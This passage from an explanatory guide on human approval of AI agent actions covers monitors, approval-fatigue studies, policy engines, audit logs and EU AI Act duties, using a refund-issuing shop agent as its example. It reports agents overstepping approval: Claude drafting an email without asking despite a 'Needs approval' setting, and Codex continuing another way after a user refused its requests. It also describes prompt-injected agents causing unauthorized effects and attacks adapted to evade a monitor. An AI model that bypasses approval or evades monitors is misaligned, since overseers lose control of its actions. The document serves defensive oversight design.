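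The researchers tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no language model. Without the links between files, detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 60%.

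They also tested the monitor as an enforcement point, with no person involved. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, carried out tasks while exposed to malicious text. When the system approved every action, the agents caused unauthorized effects in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When it blocked actions the monitor labeled "violation" or "unknown", the numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

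These results assume that the monitor sees everything the agent does. With some records missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and agents completed 77% of harmless tasks because the system blocked so many unknowns. Attacks adapted to the monitor reduced detection to 75%. The test used variations on 24 attack scenarios, so other attacks could give different results.

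A summary creates a new risk if the monitor misses something. A lead who reads "No earlier refunds on this order" may approve more confidently than one who sees no summary. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice a wrong summary, which Hossain and colleagues call a necessary next study. They suggest that the monitor block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing. At the shop, the policy engine would refuse a second refund that exceeded the order total, and a lead would see any request whose refund history the server couldn't load.

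### Standing rules that mostly say "ask"

Another way to reduce mistakes is to decide before the request arrives, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Yan's experiment compared three groups. The first approved every action by hand. For the second, a language model reviewed the actions first and let some run automatically. Each person in the third set a rule in advance, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

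All of them then supervised the same simulated day. The seven actions that went beyond the user's requests, which Yan calls overreach, included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

| | Approval of each action | Model review first | User's standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
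| Prompts about overreach approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules had so little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked only 31 overreaching actions, while the "ask" rules prompted participants about 199. Participants approved 133 of these, which made up 90% of the overreaching actions that ran.

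People were reluctant to commit to a rule about reading private information. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what the agent would need later. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the requested work.

Why they then approved more often than the other groups is less clear. Part of the difference arises because the most cautious participants had chosen "never" and weren't asked. That can't explain all of it, because among everyone with standing rules, including those who chose "never", the agent read private messages for 19 of 35 people (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) when people approved each action. Setting a rule may have made participants feel that the agent was already under control, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons, and participants in all three groups reported a high sense of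 control.

The results also depend on Yan's definition of overreach, which includes any action the assigned task didn't call for, even if the participant would have liked it. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counts as overreach, and 88% of the participants asked to approve each action allowed it, so some approvals were probably deliberate choices. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the standing-rules group instead of randomizing them. The result was similar in the original randomized sample, although only 16 people in it had standing rules.

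The model that reviewed actions performed well on this small set. It sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with three requested ones, and let the other eight run. The participants then approved almost half of the overreaching actions. Sending the right requests to a person therefore isn't enough if the prompt gives them no reason to refuse.

The shop's refund policy has the same weakness between $100 and $1,000, where the rule is effectively "ask" and protection depends on the lead who answers. A tired or hurried lead can't weaken the protection above $1,000, because the rule there is "never".

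### When review fails in everyday use

Experiments can show which screen works better, but not how people behave after months of using an agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues. The reports included confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm.

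Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. The use of automatic approval is weak evidence of how well people judge requests, although people may have turned it on because they were getting too many requests.

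When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt was uninformative. It displayed a dense one-line shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it, and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a general command for editing files. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code is in that file, even though the command looks routine.

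Zhong and colleagues conclude that users should get fewer approval prompts and should see an action's effects on files instead of the command. Their system holds an agent's file changes until the user has reviewed them. This wouldn't work for a refund once the money has left the shop, but a refund's effect is easier to show than a shell command's because the amount, order and card already describe most of it.

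The 290 reports can't show how often human approval fails, because people report lost files but rarely write a public report after refusing a bad command.

### What practitioners say about their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose several answers. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

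The interviews suggest why. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Others approved requests without much thought when they had a deadline. The first two cases are approval fatigue, but the last is closer to ordinary time pressure, which a shorter message wouldn't remove.

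About 77% of respondents said they still looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A support lead might likewise look harder at a $950 refund than at a $120 one, though nobody has tested this.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. The survey covered seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, and 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

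Developers who knew of the dangers weren't more cautious either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users could be more likely both to hear about incidents and to tire of prompts. A survey can't show what caused the association, but this one suggests that warning the leads about recent fraud cases wouldn't be enough to make them careful.

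Inspecting diffs, which show the exact lines that changed, was a more promising habit. Developers who did this approved four of the seven types of action without close review less often. This fits the experiment with four screens, because a diff gives the reviewer something specific to check. But only six of the 76 relationships tested between review habits and approvals were statistically significant, and in one of those six, developers who consulted documentation approved access to secret files without close review more often.

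Both surveys rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished implausibly fast. The percentages are therefore better evidence that careless approval is common than of its exact rate.

### How often people approve

Usage data avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue to the number of prompts.

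A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The rate is informative only when combined with the number of bad requests that people approved.

In a test by Anthropic, reported by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the classifier's rate stayed flat. Of these studies, this one measures approval fatigue most directly, although people who reach their fiftieth prompt may differ from those who stop sooner.

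Anthropic concludes that automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company ran these tests on its own product and benefits when agents work longer without interruption. A fair comparison must also count the safe commands each reviewer blocked, because a reviewer that refused everything would stop every dangerous command. The result concerns shell commands, which are often harder to read than a refund request.

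Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, the outlines the agent presents before starting work, and infers that users read plans carefully but click through approval prompts. That may well be right, but users can also reject a reasonable plan because they want a different approach, while a prompt to run a test gives them little to disagree with.

Experienced users may be shifting their attention from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, which found that these users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This approach works for a programmer who can undo an edit, but the support lead doesn't follow the customer's chat, and the shop might already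 have paid by the time she could interrupt.

### Frequent prompts or hidden review

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents tended either to ask the user often or to let a language model decide with little explanation.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions for the browser. The agent opened Gmail without requesting permission, which chat mode would have required for the same access.

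The Claude chatbot had a setting named "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes approved actions itself. In one test, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the call as not needing approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers found no way to turn this off without blocking the tool entirely. Codex was clearer because it had a separate setting for automatic review, which was off by default. When turned on, it applied to every tool in the session.

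These products are closed-source and change quickly, so their current versions may behave differently. But the Claude example shows that a user who sees few requests may think the agent is doing little, when a model is approving actions on the user's behalf. A shop that adds automatic review should therefore tell its leads which refunds the model approved, or they may assume that a colleague checked them.

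The academic proposals were better at reducing the work of setting permissions. Twelve of the 21 let users write policies in ordinary language or predicted what users would want, some from earlier decisions. Salerno and colleagues point out that predicting from past approvals is risky, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from a lead who approved 97% of refunds without reading them would also approve nearly everything. Two of the proposals updated their policies from the user's decisions without letting the user prevent or reverse the update.

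### Is approval a formality?

Anthropic's testers let 86% of dangerous commands through, which is the strongest evidence that approval is a formality. Participants in Yan's study approved 40% to 67% of the overreach they saw. If a support lead did no better, her approval would mainly record who was responsible.

But participants were responding to what they read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, unsafe approvals fell by more than half when a summary replaced the conventional prompt, while harmless approvals fell only slightly. People who pressed "Approve" without reading would have given the same answers on both screens. Yan's participants also distinguished between actions. Among those who decided on each action separately, 88% allowed the call to the airport, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was traveling.

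The results seem to depend on how much information the prompt shows and how many prompts the person has already seen. Participants made 12 decisions each in Hossain and colleagues' study and at most 18 in Yan's, so they had little time to grow tired. Anthropic's testers saw many more prompts. None of these studies tested whether a better message still helps after 50 or 500 requests.

None of these studies observed paid approvers working in a chat channel. The experiments used volunteers or people paid $10 for a simulation, and the field evidence comes from people supervising their own coding agents. A support lead who approves refunds knows the products, is accountable for the money and sees one familiar type of request, all of which could make her more accurate. But she also reads each request between other messages, perhaps on a phone, and most of the requests are honest, which could make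 her less accurate. Her error rate could be much lower or much higher than the studies suggest.

### What the refund message should show

The previous section built the lead's card from the stored arguments and the order record. The studies support parts of that design more strongly than others:

| Content | At the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | $400 to card-5519 for order 1182 | fewer unsafe approvals than with a short description |
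| The restriction and earlier events | the refund policy and any earlier refunds | a further reduction, but tested only together |
| The combined effect | "The customer will have received $800 for a $400 order" | a further reduction, but statistically uncertain |
| Whether the action is reversible | "The shop can't recall this payment" | practitioners consider it, but nobody tested showing it |

The combined effect must come from the shop's own records, and the lead should be able to open them. A long log alone would be a poor substitute. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or shortened their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

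A fixed rule should usually handle simple comparisons, such as checking an $800 total against a $400 order. The lead is more useful for questions the rules can't settle, such as whether a photo shows a cracked tank. To judge that, the lead needs to see the photo and the customer's earlier claims on the card. None of the experiments tested this kind of evidence.

The lead may also need to refuse more than a single call. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach still did what he had refused to allow. If a lead rejects the $400 refund because she suspects fraud, the agent shouldn't be able to offer $90 instead. A separate button such as "Refuse all refunds on this order" would tell the server to block later attempts, whatever the amount.

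The shop can measure how often its leads approve bad requests by occasionally posting a test request that a lead should refuse, such as a refund for an item the customer never bought. The server would record the lead's answer but never send the payment. A few tests each month, spread over busy and quiet hours, would show whether the leads still read the card after the first few weeks. The shop should tell the leads in advance that there will be tests, and use the results to improve the message or reduce the number of requests.

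## Records of who allowed what

In January, the shop's accountant finds that the shop paid $800 in refunds on order 1182, a $400 sale. An employee refunded it by phone in October, and the support agent refunded it again the same afternoon. Nobody remembers the order, so the accountant can find out why the second refund went through only if the shop kept a decision record.

### The record for order 1182

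The shop's server could store this entry for the agent's refund:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call-7f20",
  "agent": "support-agent, release 31",
  "acting_for": "cust-2071",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "1182",
    "amount": 400,
    "destination": "card-5519"
  },
  "order_facts": {
    "paid_with": "card-5519",
    "earlier_refunds": 0,
    "read_at": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z"
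  },
  "policy": {
    "decision_id": "dec-58c2",
    "revision": "refunds-41",
    "rule": "refund-needs-lead",
    "answer": "requires-approval"
  },
  "approval": {
    "id": "apr-3391",
    "answer": "approved",
    "approver": "U07LEAD1",
    "authenticated_by": "Slack login, signed request",
    "card_shown": "Refund $400.00 on order 1182 [...] Earlier refunds on this order: none",
    "shown_at": "2026-10-07T14:05:02Z",
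    "answered_at": "2026-10-07T14:12:31Z"
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "paid",
    "payment_id": "pay-6604",
    "finished_at": "2026-10-07T14:12:34Z"
  }
}
```

Each field answers a question that the accountant couldn't settle without it:

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| agent and release | Which program proposed the refund, and has the shop changed it since? |
| acting for | Whose conversation led to the refund? |
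| exact arguments | Did the shop pay what the lead approved? |
| order facts | What did the rules compare the arguments with? |
| policy revision | Which limits applied that day? |
| rule | Why did this refund go to a lead? |
| approver | Who allowed it? |
| authentication | Could someone else have pressed the button? |
| card shown | What did the approver know? |
| times | Which refund came first? |
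| result | Did the money leave the shop? |

At 14:05, Dana, the support lead, received a card that correctly listed no earlier refunds. The phone refund went out at 14:09, and she approved the card at 14:12. The record contains only one order lookup, from 14:05, so the server skipped the second lookup it should make just before paying. The shop has to fix its server. If the record had contained only Dana's name and the amount, she would probably have got the blame.

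The server should write the entry in stages: when it posts the card, when the lead answers, and when the payment finishes. An entry with an approval but no result then points to a crash before or during the payment. The server should also record refusals and edited amounts. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analyzing cases where people override an AI system. If leads keep reducing the agent's refunds for cracked coffee machines, the shop may want to change its policy.

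*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a longer chain, called decision–action lineage, from the source data through the model's inference and the decision to the action and its effects. To follow this, the shop would link the entry to the customer's messages and any documents the agent read. Those links would help the accountant investigate a suspected prompt injection, which the refund's arguments wouldn't reveal.

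### Replaying a decision from OPA's log

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can produce much of the policy part of this record. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, each log entry contains the input, the result, the time, and the revision of the policy bundle that OPA used. The entry also lists the rules that applied, but only if the developer has given them `id` annotations.

The shop can use such an entry to repeat the decision by loading the October bundle into a test copy of OPA, sending it the logged input and comparing the result with the logged one. The log holds only the bundle's revision, such as `refunds-41`, so the shop has to keep the old bundles itself, including the data file with the limits. Suppose the shop lowered the automatic limit from $100 to $50 in November. Under the new limit, a $90 refund from October would need a lead's approval, so the logged "allow" would look like a mistake.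 With the October bundle, OPA returns "allow" again.

Replay is harder if a rule calls another service, for instance to get a fraud score, because the service may return a different result in January. OPA can log the original reply, but drops it if the log entry becomes too large to upload. The refund policy avoids this because the enforcement point puts all the facts in the input.

The log can also have gaps. If the server that collects the entries returns an error, OPA keeps them and tries again later, but it discards any entries above the per-second limit if the operator has set one. Operators can write rules that leave out certain decisions. A shop that left out every "allow" to save space would have no entries for the ten $90 refunds described earlier.

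For the $400 refund, OPA's log ends at "requires-approval" and contains nothing about Dana or the payment. The enforcement point can link its own record to OPA's log entry by copying the `decision_id` that OPA returns with its answer.

### What the other backends leave behind

A webhook leaves two logs, one at the enforcement point and one at the decision service. An investigator has to match them by `call_id`, since the two clocks may differ and a retry can create several entries for one call. If the service logged "allow" but the enforcement point logged a timeout, the shop may have blocked a refund that the service had approved. If the enforcement point ran the refund and the service has no entry, the check probably failed open. When an outside company runs the service, the shop should also keep each reply, preferably a signed one like the Open Agent Passport's, so it doesn't depend on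 the company's log.

A language model acting as judge usually leaves a verdict and a written reason. The reason can mislead an investigator because nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the verdict. Suppose the judge blocks a refund and writes that the customer's account is only a day old. The shop can test this by changing the account's age to five years and submitting the request several times, since a judge's verdict can vary even between identical requests. If the judge still blocks the refund, the age probably wasn't the cause. The test needs the judge's complete input and the exact model version, so the shop should store both.

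A Slack thread shows that someone pressed a button, but it makes a poor archive. People can edit or delete messages, and a workspace can delete old ones automatically. With a 90-day limit, the thread about order 1182 would disappear on January 5, perhaps before the accountant started looking. When the shop's own server replaces the card with "Approved by Dana, 14:12", it also erases the text Dana read. The shop's app posts that line, so anyone with the app's credentials could post the same words.

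The server should therefore save the card's text when it posts the card, and Slack's signed request when the lead answers. The signature shows the shop that the request came from Slack, but it wouldn't convince a court or an auditor who distrusted the shop, because the shop shares the secret signing key with Slack and could have forged the request. A passkey signature is stronger evidence because the shop never holds the private key.

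### Signatures and hash chains

Someone with access to the log could change it later. A lead who had approved a refund for a friend might replace his own user ID with Dana's.

A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value, and changing one character of the record produces a completely different value. In the chain, each hash also covers the previous one:

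hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the record and the previous hash. If the lead changes record 57, its hash no longer matches the stored h₅₇. If he also replaces h₅₇, then h₅₈ is wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

He can still recompute every hash from 57 onward if he controls the server. He can also delete the last few records, which leaves a shorter but consistent chain. The shop can catch both by sending the latest hash each evening to a system he can't reach, such as the accountant's. Only changes to records written since the last copy would then go undetected.

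A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote each record. The log server signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it hasn't changed since. This works only while the private key stays secret. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. An agent that could read the log server's private key could sign false entries.

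Neither method shows that a decision was right. If a bug put the wrong card in `paid_with`, the chain would preserve that error. The methods also don't show that the log is complete, because a script that contacted the payment service directly would leave no record to sign. The shop can look for missing entries by comparing the log with the payment company's statement. Every refund made with the agent's credential should match one record, and every record marked "paid" should match one refund.

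### Personal data in the log

The record for order 1182 contains a customer number, a card reference and possibly a complaint in the customer's own words. Logging complete arguments helps investigators, but it also copies customer data into the log, which often has more readers than the customer database.

OPA can remove or replace fields before it uploads an entry. The operator writes a masking policy:

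```rego
package system.log

mask contains "/input/context/stated_reason"

mask contains {
    "op": "upsert",
    "path": "/input/action/properties/destination",
    "value": "hidden"
}
```

The first rule deletes the customer's complaint, and the second replaces the card. OPA lists both changes in the entry, so a reader can tell that the deleted field once existed.

Masking the card can change the result of a replay, though. The refund policy requires the destination to match `paid_with`, and "hidden" doesn't match card-5519, so a replay would deny a refund that OPA had originally sent to a lead. If the shop replaced both cards with "hidden", they would always match, and even a refund to a thief's card would seem to pass the check on replay. It is better to replace each card with a code that stays the same for that card. The shop's example already does this, because card-5519 is an internal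 reference and the real card number never reaches OPA. But the reference is still personal data as long as the shop can use it to look up the customer.

Deleting a record also breaks the hash chain at that point, which is a problem if a customer has the right to have his data erased. The shop can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate table and putting only their hash in the chain. It should add a random value to the details before hashing them, or someone could guess the contents by hashing likely combinations of amount and card. After the shop deletes the details and the random value, the rest of the chain can still be verified. The accountant could still see that a decision was made, but not what it was about.

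### NIST's guidance on agent identity

NIST has started a project on agent identity and authorization. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". It also asks how to tie an agent's action to the human who authorized it, so that this person can't plausibly deny having done so, which security engineers call non-repudiation. The paper leaves both questions open.

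Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published in October, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it can't alter. The `agent` and `acting_for` fields fit the identity requirement, provided that the agent doesn't log in as an employee. The logging requirement calls for a log server outside the agent's reach. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide.

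NIST is also concerned that approval fatigue can weaken accountability and non-repudiation, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026). Dana might admit pressing the button on her fortieth card of the day and still reasonably deny having agreed to what was on it. NIST mentions one alternative, having a person approve a "flight plan" that limits the agent's actions in advance. The record of each call would then need to identify the plan that permitted it.

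### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. An agent that issues refunds for coffee machines is probably not high-risk. The exact boundary is still unsettled, because the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

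Suppose the shop reuses its approval system for an agent that screens job applications, and a manager must approve each rejection in Slack. Three articles then matter:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 26** covers deployers, the organizations that use the system. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
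- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market or in use before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 even for these systems.

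Article 12 is much less specific than the record for order 1182. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The one exception shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* is remote biometric identification, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. No such list requires the hiring agent's logs to include the manager's name or the text she read.

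The reviewer's name is still important under Article 26. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It says the real evidence is the named reviewer, her authority to decide, what triggers her intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The approval server could supply most of this evidence, unlike a Slack thread that expires after 90 days.

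The six-month minimum can also be too short for an investigation. If the accountant had checked refunds only once a year, the shop might already have deleted October's entries. But the European Commission's *Article 26* makes the minimum subject to data protection law, so the minimum doesn't justify keeping every customer message forever.

### Would a Slack approval count as oversight?

A Slack button could be part of the oversight that Article 14 requires, but it wouldn't be enough alone. European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. For the hiring agent, a Slack card would cover these abilities only partly:

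| Ability | What the card offers | What the shop must add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | one proposed rejection | training, and a view of the applications the manager never sees |
| Stay aware of over-reliance on the system | nothing by itself | training, and occasional test requests |
| Interpret the output correctly | the agent's reasons | the application itself |
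| Disregard, override or reverse the output | a "Refuse" button | a way to reopen a rejected application |
| Stop the system safely | nothing | a control that halts the agent |

Article 14 of the Act calls for effective oversight, but it sets no maximum error rate or number of requests per hour for the manager. Her approval rate alone wouldn't show whether she was careful, so the shop should be able to produce the cards she saw and her results on test requests.

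It is also unclear who would be responsible if she approved everything without reading. The provider, which develops the system, has to enable her to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer has to choose and support her. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* calls this division of responsibility asymmetric. A shop that built its own hiring agent would probably be both provider and deployer. The 2026 amendment includes Articles 12, 14 and 26 among the subjects of the Commission's planned guidelines, which may partly settle the question.

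A deployer may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system only after at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, except in certain law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases. An approval server would have to hold the action until both people had answered. It should probably also hide the first person's answer from the second, though the article doesn't define "separately".

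## Combining the backends: delay, staffing and failure

Operators usually arrange the backends in a chain, where a policy engine decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a person. At the shop, the engine allows a $60 refund and denies a $1,200 one, and only refunds between the two limits reach a support lead. A longer chain might add a webhook to a fraud service, or a language model as judge. The enforcement point then has to combine several answers about one refund into a single decision.

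### Rules for combining answers

The safest rules give priority to the most restrictive answer:

1. If any backend denies the call, the enforcement point blocks it.
2. If no backend denies the call but at least one escalates it, a person decides.
3. The person's approval settles the escalation but can't override a denial.
4. A backend that gives no answer counts as a denial.

Suppose the shop has added the fraud service. These are some possible results:

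| Refund to the original card | Policy engine | Fraud service | Support lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | allow | allow | not needed | pay |
| $60 | allow | no reply | not needed | block |
| $400 | escalate | allow | approves | pay |
| $400 | escalate | allow | no reply | block |
| $400 | escalate | deny | not needed | block |
| $1,200 | deny | not needed | not needed | block |

The server should consult the lead last. The order of the checks doesn't change the result, but if the server posted her card before consulting the fraud service, she could spend half a minute on a refund that the service then blocked.

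A denial that nobody can override will sometimes be wrong. If a customer deserves a refund for a $1,200 espresso machine that arrived broken, but the agent isn't allowed to issue it, a manager can do so under her own login without giving the agent any new authority. Anthropic handles its strictest denials similarly. If Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks a command that would send code or passwords outside the company, the user has to switch to another mode or run the command himself.

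Claude Code's permission rules follow the same ranking. Anthropic explains that the program checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and uses the first match. "Deny" and "ask" rules still apply when a hook returns "allow". For unattended agents, the `dontAsk` mode turns every permission prompt into a denial.

A developer can still put a check where it never runs. Anthropic's library for building agents calls the `canUseTool` callback only if no earlier step has approved or denied the tool call. If a developer puts the refund limit in that callback but also lists `issue_refund` among the allowed tools, the library approves every refund without checking the limit. Anthropic recommends putting checks that must always run in a `PreToolUse` hook.

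### A model judge in the chain

Claude Code's auto mode puts a language model between fixed rules and human approval. The fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project. The model acts as a classifier and reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. If it blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer.

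The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
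| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more bad calls through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A refund judge could make the same mistake if a customer mentioned that a lead had approved his last refund.

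The test with 1,053 dangerous commands suggests that adding a person catches few of the commands the classifier misses. The classifier alone blocked 937 commands, and requiring approval from both the classifier and the human testers would have raised that to 943. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, and they approved 800 that it blocked. A second reviewer adds protection only if she notices different things from the first. A support lead might, since she can examine a photo of the cracked coffee machine and knows which models often break.

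The judge can also send a person only the cases it is unsure about. Yan simulated this with a classifier that sorts tools by their consequences. When a rule forbade one category, 14% of the tools in that category got past it. Sending low-confidence results to the user cut this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that caused an interruption from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong.

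### How long the agent waits

Suppose an agent makes *n* tool calls, one after another. The engine takes *t* seconds to check each call, a share *q* of the calls goes to a person, and the person answers after *h* seconds on average. The checks add this much time:

n(t + qh)

For *t*, the median of 0.053 seconds at Uchibeke's hosted service will do, although it excludes the network. The other values are assumptions. A session has 50 calls, 4% of them need approval, and the lead takes 300 seconds to answer:

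50 × (0.053 + 0.04 × 300) ≈ 603 seconds

The session takes about ten minutes longer. The two approvals add 600 seconds, and the engine adds less than 3. Doubling the engine's speed would save 1.3 seconds, while removing one approval would save five minutes. Even a model judge would add at most 10 seconds to the session, based on Uchibeke's figure of 50 to 200 milliseconds per call, which appears to be a rough estimate.

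Very different waits can also average 300 seconds. If nine requests take one minute each and the tenth takes 41, the average is five minutes, but the tenth request has passed the shop's 30-minute limit. The shop should count expired requests as well as measure the average.

The formula assumes the agent stops at every request. If an agent that processes returns can post both requests at once and work on other orders in the meantime, the waits overlap and the session loses at most five minutes. A customer asking about one $400 refund still has to wait for the lead.

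### How much work the requests make

If the shop's agents make 5,000 tool calls a day and 4% need approval, the leads receive 200 requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with a summary of the action's consequences. Suppose two of the 200 requests are harmful and the leads make mistakes as often as the participants did:

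| Per day | Conventional prompt | Consequence summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Harmful refunds approved, out of 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless refunds refused, out of 198 | about 16 | about 28 |

By these figures, the summary adds about an hour and a half of reading for each harmful refund it stops, and the leads turn away about 19 more honest customers. That could be worthwhile for $950 refunds but probably not for $120 ones. The time estimate is also likely too low, because it uses medians, which give little weight to the slowest decisions, and leaves out the time a lead needs to return to her other work.

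The error rates may not apply to the shop, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful and only 1% of the shop's are. A lead who has just seen 99 good refund requests will probably approve a larger share of both honest and fraudulent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend further studies that vary the share of harmful requests.

Anthropic's test was closer to the shop's situation in this respect, since each tester saw only one dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. If the leads did no better, they would approve an average of 1.7 of the two harmful refunds each day. A refund is easier to understand than a shell command, so the true figure may well be between 0.5 and 1.7.

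### Ways to send fewer requests

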